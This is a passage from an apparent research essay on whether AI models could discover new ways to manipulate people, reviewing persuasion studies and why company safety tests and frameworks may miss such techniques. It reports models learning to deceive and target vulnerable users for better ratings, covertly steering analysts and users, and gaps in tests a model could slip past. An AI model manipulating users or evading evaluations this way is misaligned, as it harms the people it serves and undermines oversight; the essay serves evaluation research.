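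*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts sided with the agent in 86% of the choices about method, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

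The agent's preferences on the four choices about method were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a weaker effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). So someone who wanted a particular conclusion might do better to influence how the analysts measure success than to argue for the conclusion. But the 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

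Again, the techniques aren't new. Statisticians have long known that a series of reasonable choices about method can decide a result, and a consultant who frames a client's options strongly influences what the client picks. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along, or whether a human colleague who had done the same share of the work would have had less influence, because they compared the agent only with a 50% baseline. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The unusual part is that one model can influence thousands of analyses in the same direction at once, while the analysts who sign them believe the choices were their own.

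### Training on people's reactions

In all of these experiments, researchers told a model what to argue, and the model used what it had learned from human writing. That seems unlikely to produce a technique nobody has used. Training on people's reactions is more likely to produce one, because it can reward any technique that works, even one nobody has named. The adversaries that steered players in laboratory games learned this way, though from a model of people rather than directly from people.

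The 2025 political study took a step in this direction by using 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This made open models from Meta 2.3 points more persuasive. The smaller of them, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points.

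Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations barely changed how persuasive the models were. One possible reason is that some people in those conversations were ready to change their minds whatever the chatbot wrote.

It is not clear what the reward model was selecting for. With its help, the open models made about 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that explains about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The share would be larger if each claim matters more when there are few of them, as the debater study suggests. Even so, a good part of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps better-chosen facts, a friendlier tone, or a pattern no one has described. Of all the results on persuasive chatbots, this unexplained gain leaves the most room for a new technique.

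The method only chose among replies the chatbots would have written anyway, though, so it could not have taken them very far from what they already did. An odd tactic that a chatbot uses in one reply out of a thousand will be among 12 candidates only about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning on people's reactions would change the chatbot itself, so a tactic that starts out rare could become common if it keeps working.

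### Learning which users to manipulate

Companies can train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more easily than on changes of opinion. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

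Suppose 70% of ordinary users give an honest reply a thumbs up, and 40% give a manipulative reply one. Among vulnerable users, 50% give the honest reply a thumbs up and 90% give the manipulative reply one.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulates everyone | 41.0% |
| Is honest with everyone | 69.6% |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 70.4% |

Manipulating every user scores poorly, so training removes that strategy. Targeting only vulnerable users raises the average score by less than a point, but training can still teach it because the model adjusts its behaviour to what each user writes. In conversations with vulnerable users, the manipulative reply scores 40 points higher, so training pushes the model towards it there. Ordinary conversations counteract this only if the model can't tell the two groups apart. A tester who read 100 random conversations would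 have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

Simulated users respond only to tactics that the simulation allows for, whether its designers put them in or a model learned them from human writing. The experiment with simulated users could therefore miss new techniques that would work on real users.

Some evidence from real users suggests that rewarding chatbots for user approval would reinforce the wrong behaviour. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average.

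The pattern partly reversed when users seemed to have acted on the conversation, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. Their ratings were less positive than average, and some said they regretted what they had done. But users who had come to believe something false and acted on it still gave high ratings. Training on later feedback might correct some of the problem, but it would miss people who never discover that they were wrong. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

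Anthropic's data show how people rate such exchanges but not what a model would learn from the ratings. They suggest that a model could identify people to target. The company used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge each conversation from its text and checked the method against human judgements. Claude found severe signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 conversation in 300. A milder form of susceptibility appeared in the conspiracy experiments, where people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the AI took.

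The behaviour was mostly familiar. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude usually agreed with what the user already thought, and users often asked for its verdict and accepted it with little resistance. Flatterers have long worked this way, and swindlers have long sought out lonely or desperate people. A model trained on users' approval could do both in millions of conversations without anyone intending it to.

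### How to recognise a new technique

If a chatbot persuades by applying a known technique faster, its advantage should disappear when it has to match a human's speed and number of claims. If it uses an unknown technique, it should keep some advantage that known techniques can't explain. Slowing the AI down was a good first test, but the researchers in these studies ran it on models that had only received instructions, not on models trained to persuade, where a new technique is more likely to appear.

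Researchers could next use scientific regret minimisation, a method psychologists have used to find mistakes in theories of choice. They would train a network to predict changes of opinion from full transcripts, and fit a simpler model that uses only the number of claims, their accuracy, the length of the messages and the use of each established strategy. If both predicted opinion change equally well in new conversations, there would be no sign of a new technique. If the network did better, researchers could look for new techniques in the conversations where the two models' predictions differed most.

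People who persuade for a living could then read those conversations and say whether they recognise the method. Researchers would then need to add the suspected technique to some messages, leave it out of otherwise identical ones, and test both on new people. This test is needed because the network might only have learned to identify people who were about to change their minds anyway.

This would require thousands of transcripts, each marked with how far the person's opinion moved. Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 example conversations from the debater study. They keep the rest private, partly to protect participants' personal data and partly because the transcripts could be used to train more persuasive models.

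## Would current tests of frontier models detect a new technique?

AI companies test their most capable models, known as frontier models, before release, and some of these tests now cover manipulation. The manipulation tests measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative methods, or efficacy, which is how much the model changes what people believe or do. A propensity test finds only the methods its designers thought to look for. An efficacy test can detect any method, even one without a name, but only if the method works in the situations tested and on enough of the participants.

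### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, measured both. Its nine studies tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two food supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges.

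Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to put more money into the risky fund. In about half of the conversations, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative methods. In the rest, it could choose its methods but was instructed not to use deception or made-up information.

Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. For example, they could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or spend part of their bonus on a donation, an investment or a purchase. The researchers revealed at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictional.

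The table shows where Gemini had a significantly larger effect than the cards, and where telling it to manipulate made a significant difference.

| Subject | Gemini did better than the cards at | Telling it to manipulate helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | strengthening opinions, reversing them, getting signatures | nothing |
| Finance | strengthening opinions, reversing them, getting people to invest their bonus | strengthening opinions |
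| Health | reversing opinions, but only when told to manipulate | reversing opinions |

In the health studies, Gemini without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. The cards may have been unusually persuasive there because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

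To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

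Propensity did not predict efficacy well. In the policy studies, Gemini used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies when told to, but its effect on opinions or actions was not significantly larger. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those that maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings tended to change them more. These correlations don't establish what caused the changes, since Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

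If Gemini persuaded people mostly by giving them information, as chatbots seem to in political conversations, we would expect manipulative cues to add little. But the results would look much the same if Gemini had used an effective technique that was not among the eight.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more willing to act but less likely to strengthen their opinions. A test run in one country could therefore miss a technique that works mainly in another.

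### What each measure misses

A longer list of cues would catch more known methods but would not solve the problem of unknown ones. Suppose a chatbot finds that people agree to more if it asks about their weekend three messages before making a request. Nothing in that conversation is false, frightening or urgent, so a judge using the eight definitions would not flag it.

Human reviewers wouldn't necessarily do better. The DeepMind researchers checked their judge against 5,401 annotations by crowd workers, and against others by experts and members of their own team. This shows whether the judge agrees with people about what counts as manipulation. If people can't tell that a technique is manipulative, a judge won't learn to detect it from their annotations.

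Some tests count attempts to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories and controversial claims almost every time they were asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since improved, while Google's have become worse. These results help assess the risk of propagandists using chatbots, but the test counts familiar and new methods of persuasion alike and does not measure whether they would work.

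Efficacy tests avoid this problem because they measure what people do afterwards. If the question about the weekend made more people sign a petition, researchers would count more signatures even if nobody knew why. But each participant in the DeepMind studies had one text conversation with a stranger, so a technique that needs weeks of contact, a voice, or detailed knowledge of the person could not have worked. The researchers list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not cover.

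Efficacy tests also don't identify why a model succeeds. If next year's model gets twice as many signatures, it may have found a new technique, or it may just have more facts about the policy. Comparing the model with cards can't settle which explanation is right, because a good conversation differs from a card in many ways.

### Simulated people

Tests with simulated people are cheap enough to cover many more situations. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six language models in six environments.

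| Environment | The model's task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | State how much it values a resource that it will share | How often it overstates the value by more than 10% |
| Debate | Argue for a false claim before three jurors | Whether the jurors' average belief moves by at least 10 points |
| Village | Give tokens to a common pool | The share of tokens it keeps |
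| Sales | Answer a buyer's five questions about a product | The share of false or misleading answers |
| Committee | Rate candidates while secretly linked to one | How much it favours that candidate |
| Inbox | Sort a user's email, with secret orders to bury one topic | How much more often it buries that topic than others |

The researchers varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how large the reward was, and how much manipulation would help. They then ranked the models by how much each manipulated when the instructions permitted it.

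The rankings in the first five environments were almost unrelated. The average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in the sales task.

Correlations between rankings of only six models are noisy. Two random rankings of six typically have a correlation of about 0.45, positive or negative, so the result for any one pair of environments means little. The average over ten pairs is more reliable and counts against a strong general tendency to manipulate, though a weak one remains possible. The environments also measure different things. Keeping tokens in the village game is selfish but needn't mislead anyone, while persuading jurors takes skill at arguing, so a low correlation between the two is not very surprising.

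In the debate, sales and committee tasks, where the model could distort facts or judgements, its behaviour depended most on how much manipulation would help. In the bargaining and village tasks, it depended more on rewards and instructions. Zaman and colleagues predicted that the inbox task would resemble the bargaining and village tasks, and it did for all six models. Testers who vary only the instructions could therefore miss even a familiar kind of lie about a defective product.

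Most of these environments could not reveal a new way of influencing people. The buyer in the sales task follows a script and asks the same five questions whatever the seller says. If a seller answered all five accurately, but in an order that made real customers ignore the defects, it would still get a perfect score for honesty.

The debates do measure an effect, but on AI jurors, so they can miss tricks that exploit human fatigue or embarrassment and flag others that work only on AI. Simulated people can also change how the tested model behaves. When the DeepMind researchers replaced participants with simulated ones, Gemini used manipulative cues more often, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. Simulations can help find candidate techniques cheaply, as with the programs that learned to steer players in reward games, but only tests on people can show whether a candidate works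 on them.

### How many people a test needs

A test with real people can still miss a technique if too few take part. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people on a yes/no outcome, such as signing a petition, and about half of each group says yes. The difference between the groups varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5/n). By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of such a result, known as 80% power, the true difference d must be about 2.8 standard errors:

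d = 2.8 × √(0.5/n), which gives n = 2.8² × 0.5/d² ≈ 4/d²

| True difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people a test needs to detect it. This makes techniques that work on only a few people very hard to detect. If a technique makes one person in twenty 20 percentage points more likely to say yes and has no effect on anyone else, the share of people who say yes rises by 1 percentage point. A test would need 40,000 people per group to detect that reliably.

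Each of DeepMind's nine studies had around 370 people per group, enough to reliably detect differences of about 10 points. Pooling the three countries gives about 1,100 people per group for each subject, enough to detect differences of about 6 points. The measures of opinion had less power because each participant could count towards either strengthening or reversal, but not both. So although the policy studies found no significant gain from telling Gemini to manipulate, they could have missed a gain of several points.

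An AI company can afford to pay for large tests, though finding enough suitable participants may be harder. AUTOCOG, the system that ran its own psychology experiments, paid people $0.80 for six to eight minutes. At that rate, 80,000 participants would cost $64,000. The actual cost would be higher because real conversations would take longer and recruitment websites charge fees.

Researchers can also learn more from each participant by asking for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 6,300 people per group are enough to detect an average shift of 1 point.

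Knowing who is susceptible would help even more. If researchers could identify the one person in twenty whom the technique affects, they would need only 100 such people per group, which would mean screening about 2,000 people for each group.

Usually nobody knows which trait matters, and testing many traits creates false alarms. If researchers test 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result even when the technique does nothing. A standard correction for 20 tests raises the number of susceptible people needed from 100 to about 190 per group, and the number of people to screen to about 3,700. That is still less than a tenth of 40,000, but it is enough only if the right trait is among the 20.

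### A test designed to find new techniques

The DeepMind studies tested a model that was instructed to influence people but not specially trained to do so. A test for new techniques should instead use a model trained on people's real responses, because that training is more likely to produce a new technique.

The target has to be harmless, because it would be unethical to train a model to harm participants. Researchers could offer people two raffle tickets with the same prize and the same odds, and reward the model whenever someone takes the blue one. Nobody loses by choosing blue, and if participants chose it more often than a comparison group not exposed to the model, the difference would be due to the model. However, people may guard their choices more carefully when they have something to lose, so success in this test would not show that the model could steer them into harmful choices.

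Researchers would then need to test the result on new people. Suppose a program tries 100 equally good messages on 400 people each. The top message will score about 6 points above the average by chance alone. Retesting it on the same 400 people would not show whether its lead was luck, but testing it on a new group would. The new group should also face somewhat different choices, to show whether the technique works beyond the original ones.

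The comparison group matters as much as the number of people. To show that a technique is new, researchers should compare the trained model with the best known method, matched for speed, length and number of claims. If the known method moves people by 10 points and the trained model by 12, the test has to detect a 2-point difference, which takes about 10,000 people per group. A comparison with cards would show a large effect, but not whether any of it came from a new technique.

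To avoid mistaking chance differences for susceptibility, researchers could use half of the participants to identify which kinds of people respond most and the other half to check the finding. They should report the effect on those people separately from the average. An average near zero could result from a technique that pushes some people towards the target and others away from it.

Some techniques need repeated contact. The programs that steered players with rewards had 100 choices, and used the early ones to set up the later ones. A conversation of five exchanges gives a model little chance to do that. A better test would bring people back over several weeks, then check whether the effect lasts after the contact stops.

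Finally, to work out what the model did, researchers would need a log of everything it controlled, including the timing and order of its messages and any options it withheld. As with chatbot transcripts, they could then test the suspected technique on its own and ask experienced persuaders, and perhaps fraud investigators, whether they already know it.

A test of this kind would produce a model trained to influence people, along with instructions for training another. Whoever runs the test would have to protect both, which may be one reason to leave such tests to a government institute or a few specialised teams.

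### Google's threshold

Google has the most explicit rule on manipulation of any developer. It announced a threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the current wording is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

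Google also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches the main one. If a model reaches the main threshold, Google will release it only after an internal body has accepted a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google calls the main threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches it, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society can defend itself.

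The threshold depends on effects, so a powerful new technique would count even if nobody could describe it, as long as Google tested a situation in which it works. A weak technique used on a hundred million people might not count, because "substantially" seems to refer to how much beliefs and behaviour change.

The rules for updated models leave another gap. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it starts by checking whether the model has become materially more capable, partly by looking at general benchmarks. But further training on users' ratings could teach a model to flatter or mislead people without improving its scores in mathematics or coding, so general benchmarks are a poor way to detect this kind of change. Google might still notice it, because it may also rerun lighter versions of its risk tests and says it learns from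 monitoring after release.

### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main risks to measure before releasing a model. It dropped the category in April 2025 with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework also lists risks that need more research, and persuasion is not among them.

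OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Persuasion could meet the novelty criterion without any new technique, because OpenAI also counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost. The last criterion is harder to meet, because manipulation tends to work gradually and people can sometimes change their minds back. A slow shift in what millions of people believe could do a lot of damage and still not meet OpenAI's criteria.

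Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. But an AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous thought it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, and said the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out capability tiers for the other three (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but not for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. When OpenAI announced the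 new document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its safety rules.

This argument has some merit, because after release a company can observe real users, with real stakes, over months, which no laboratory study can do. Monitoring suits OpenAI's example of influence operations because investigators can look for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously. It is less suited to detecting new techniques. If a chatbot has learned to steer ordinary users, there may be no suspicious account to find, and without a comparison group nobody knows what those users would otherwise have done. The company could create a comparison group by randomly giving users different versions of a model and comparing their later choices. Software companies routinely run such experiments, though usually to see which version people use more.

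OpenAI began revising its rules again in August 2026, for other reasons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company decided to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability and another model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has sections on containing models during research, monitoring them during internal use, and preventing misuse and misalignment after release, but none of its headings mentions persuasion.

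### What the latest system cards cover

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, published when the model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model deceives users about its coding work, and conversations about mental health with simulated users. Both are relevant to manipulation, but the card's first nine chapters have no heading on persuasion or manipulation. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assessed capabilities in the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework.

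Other developers do include manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of four main areas of risk, and the DeepMind evaluation describes the methods behind that model's results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation alongside those on weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic has published studies of influence in realistic use. One analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, covering far more people than any experiment could. But a language model judged those conversations from their text, so it would probably have missed a technique that looks harmless in writing.

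The company's trial with 50 analysts measured what people chose, so its results would also reflect a technique nobody had named. But with about 25 analysts randomly assigned to each group, by the formula above, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. The agent's 17-point effect on the final recommendation was, unsurprisingly, not significant. A new technique with an effect of that size would be very valuable to a seller, but a trial of 50 people would usually miss it.

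### European law

According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that manipulate people through "subliminal techniques" or exploit their vulnerabilities, but only if the practices cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary of how it follows that code.

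Both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its results, so using a new technique would not in itself exempt a company. But a violation would be hard to prove. Suppose a shopping assistant with 50 million users moves one choice in a hundred towards a slightly worse product. If every user makes one choice, that produces 500,000 worse choices, though each affected customer loses perhaps a dollar and cannot tell that they were affected. A regulator would have to show that the technique works, which takes a comparison of about 40,000 people per group, usually with data that only the company has. It would then have to argue that many small losses add up to significant harm.

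## How far could the discovery of new techniques go?

Current tests could easily miss a new technique, so any forecast has to rest on indirect evidence. One argument for expecting little starts from how well existing theories already predict people's choices. It has three premises:

1. Small gap: existing theories predict choices almost as well as any model could.
2. Same accuracy everywhere: they would predict just as well in any situation an influencer might create.
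3. Theory is enough: a designer whose theory predicts how people respond to every offer can already find the best offer, so unknown patterns would add little.

If all three are true, machines will find few techniques that work much better than the ones people already have.

### Why a small gap in prediction doesn't limit steering

The gap is small for simple gambles such as the Zurich lotteries but larger for moves in four-in-a-row and for made-up coin flips, so the first premise holds only for some kinds of choice.

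The size of the gap also depends on the data a model has. A company that knows what a person was reading a minute earlier may be able to predict a choice that a network given only the payoffs cannot.

The premise that theory is enough is close to correct. Suppose a theory's predicted chance of acceptance is always within 2 percentage points of the true chance, and a designer picks the offer that the theory rates highest. At worst, the theory overrates that offer by 2 points and underrates the best one by 2 points, so the chosen offer's true chance of acceptance is at most 4 points below that of the best offer.

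But this works only if the theory is accurate for every possible offer, and researchers measure average accuracy on ordinary ones. Suppose a theory is right about 999 offers in a thousand but predicts that 50% of people will accept the last one, when 90% would. That mistake adds only 0.4²/1,000 = 0.00016 to its mean squared error. Hong and colleagues' version of prospect theory had an error of 0.0200 on the large gambles dataset. A researcher would hardly notice such a small difference, but a seller who found that one offer could make it to every customer.

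A small average gap therefore doesn't limit how far someone can steer people. Simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues also suggest this, since an adversary built for a textbook learner was much worse at steering their model of people than one built for that model.

None of this shows that large effects remain undiscovered. A program that searches for extreme situations also finds ones where its model extrapolates wrongly, and the learned adversary steered real people no better than a program two students had written by hand. Researchers would have to test unusual offers on many real people to find out how much is left to discover.

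### Testing on millions of people

Large platforms can do this. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta, the owner of Facebook. A language model writes new versions of a human-written message. A predictor trained on past test results ranks them, and the language model uses the ranking to write a second batch. Meta then sends the most promising versions to real recipients and, as results come in, sends the ones that do well more often.

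The largest test sent 10 human-written and 40 AI-written versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million recipients. People opened the best AI version 45.1% more often than the best human one. In two smaller tests, the best AI version led by 46.7% for a phone notification and 36.2% for another email.

The predictor was bad at identifying the best versions. The one it ranked first came 43rd out of 50, and none of its top ten beat the best human version. Its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human one, as Lee and colleagues point out, but 30 versions picked at random would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the ranking helped. The predictor may have been more useful for guiding the rewriting, though the largest test had no unguided AI versions for comparison. According to a second, independent predictor, one round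 of guided rewriting improved the versions, but further rounds undid part of the gain.

The test also included four times as many AI versions as human ones. AI versions took the top six places, which would happen about 24% of the time if human and AI versions were equally good. They took eight of the top ten, exactly their share of the emails tested. Much of the gain may therefore have come from trying more versions. This weakens the argument from remaining predictability, because a company that can write and test 50 versions doesn't need a good theory or a good predictor.

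Meta has also trained a model directly on people's reactions, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which got more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write ads that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week test in 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers, those given this model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained to imitate well-written ads. An increase of that size would raise a 3% click rate to about 3.2%.

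Training on real reactions seems the most likely way to produce a new technique, and in this test it produced a modest gain. The model's wording may have had a larger effect than the test measured, because advertisers could ignore or edit its suggestions. The test doesn't show whether the model used any technique a good copywriter wouldn't recognise. It also can't show whether total clicks would rise if every advertiser had the model, since ads compete for the same people's attention.

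This kind of search is getting cheaper outside the platforms too, as AUTOCOG's low-cost experiments show.

### Personal data and long relationships

Companies also hold records that no academic has. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that text with thousands of voters at once, record what each one wants, and use the answers to shape later campaign messages. Knowing such things about people barely made the chatbots in the large British study of political persuasion more persuasive, but those chatbots were talking to strangers. People may respond differently to an assistant they use every week.

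*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this. The researchers built an assistant, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. They asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. For the next eight weeks, the new assistant covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

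Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the assistant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the assistant's influence was growing.

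The effect was small partly because the assistant rarely found an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Assignment to the covert assistant raised the share of people who saw at least one of its arguments by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on those people was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The shortage of openings therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weak effect on people who saw the arguments accounts for a factor of about five.

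A typical covert conversation had only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The effect of the covert arguments may also have faded. It was about twice as large among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey, but Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal.

The study is strong evidence that a familiar assistant can't change people's politics just by dropping hints. It is weaker evidence about what a determined company could do, because the researchers told the assistant to be discreet and did not train it on what changed people's minds. A few months with a general assistant is also very different from a year with a chatbot that someone treats as a friend.

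### When people ask for advice

The assistant had to wait for openings because few people bring up basic income, but shoppers create the opening themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

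| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The reported score is the average across people.

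The effect is large, but the stakes were low. The book was free, and the sponsored titles were no worse than the others on average because the researchers chose them at random. After the experiment, people could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books the researchers had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

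In both studies, persuasion was less effective when it was discreet. Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing reduced sponsored choices by a third. But it still led to far more of them than the search page did, because every reader had come to choose a book.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

People can learn to resist such techniques. In the basic income study, participants with the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less. Research described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests that people who know more about how AI models work are harder for the models to persuade.

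Users can also defend themselves with the chatbot's help. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) looks at what users can do about sponsored recommendations. The best short instruction a user could give cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect bias before they try this, and fewer than one in four readers in the book experiment noticed any when the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

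Arguing back, an ordinary defence against persuasion, may even be weaker against machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person did. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine.

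When rivals use the same technique, their gains can cancel out. If both parties in an election use it, for example, neither gains much. Something similar may be happening in sales. *Dear Sir or Madam, please ignore the nine emails* (Gupta, 2026) reports a survey of sellers and sales leaders in which 77% said AI had improved their results. Yet getting a first meeting now takes 6 to 10 contacts, up from 1 to 5 in 2018. This is weak evidence, because a lot else has changed since then.

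Competition also does less to protect buyers than to protect sellers' market shares. If ten shops all get better at writing tempting emails, none gains on the others, but customers may still buy more. And a person talking to a chatbot may not hear from a rival who would argue the other side.

Slow feedback is a harder problem for an influencer. Suppose 2% of people who see an ad click on it and 0.1% buy something. To reliably detect a 10% relative improvement, a company needs about 80,000 people per version if it counts clicks and about 1.6 million if it counts purchases. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks for this reason, although advertisers mostly care about purchases. Lee and colleagues report opens and other engagement but not sales, and warn that their method may not suit goals that take a long time to measure. The problem is worse for a political campaign, because elections are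 years apart and the ballot is secret.

Finally, a technique that works on one group may not work on another. In experiments with chatbots that supported election candidates, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American. Which group is more susceptible also depends on the technique. The covert assistant had more effect on opponents of basic income than on supporters (0.057 versus 0.022 standard deviations), partly because arguments against the policy were harder to slip in. The open conversation had more effect on supporters (0.42 versus 0.22). A company that worked out whom to target with one technique might therefore have to work it out again for the next.

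### Why hasn't strong persuasion shown up in the world?

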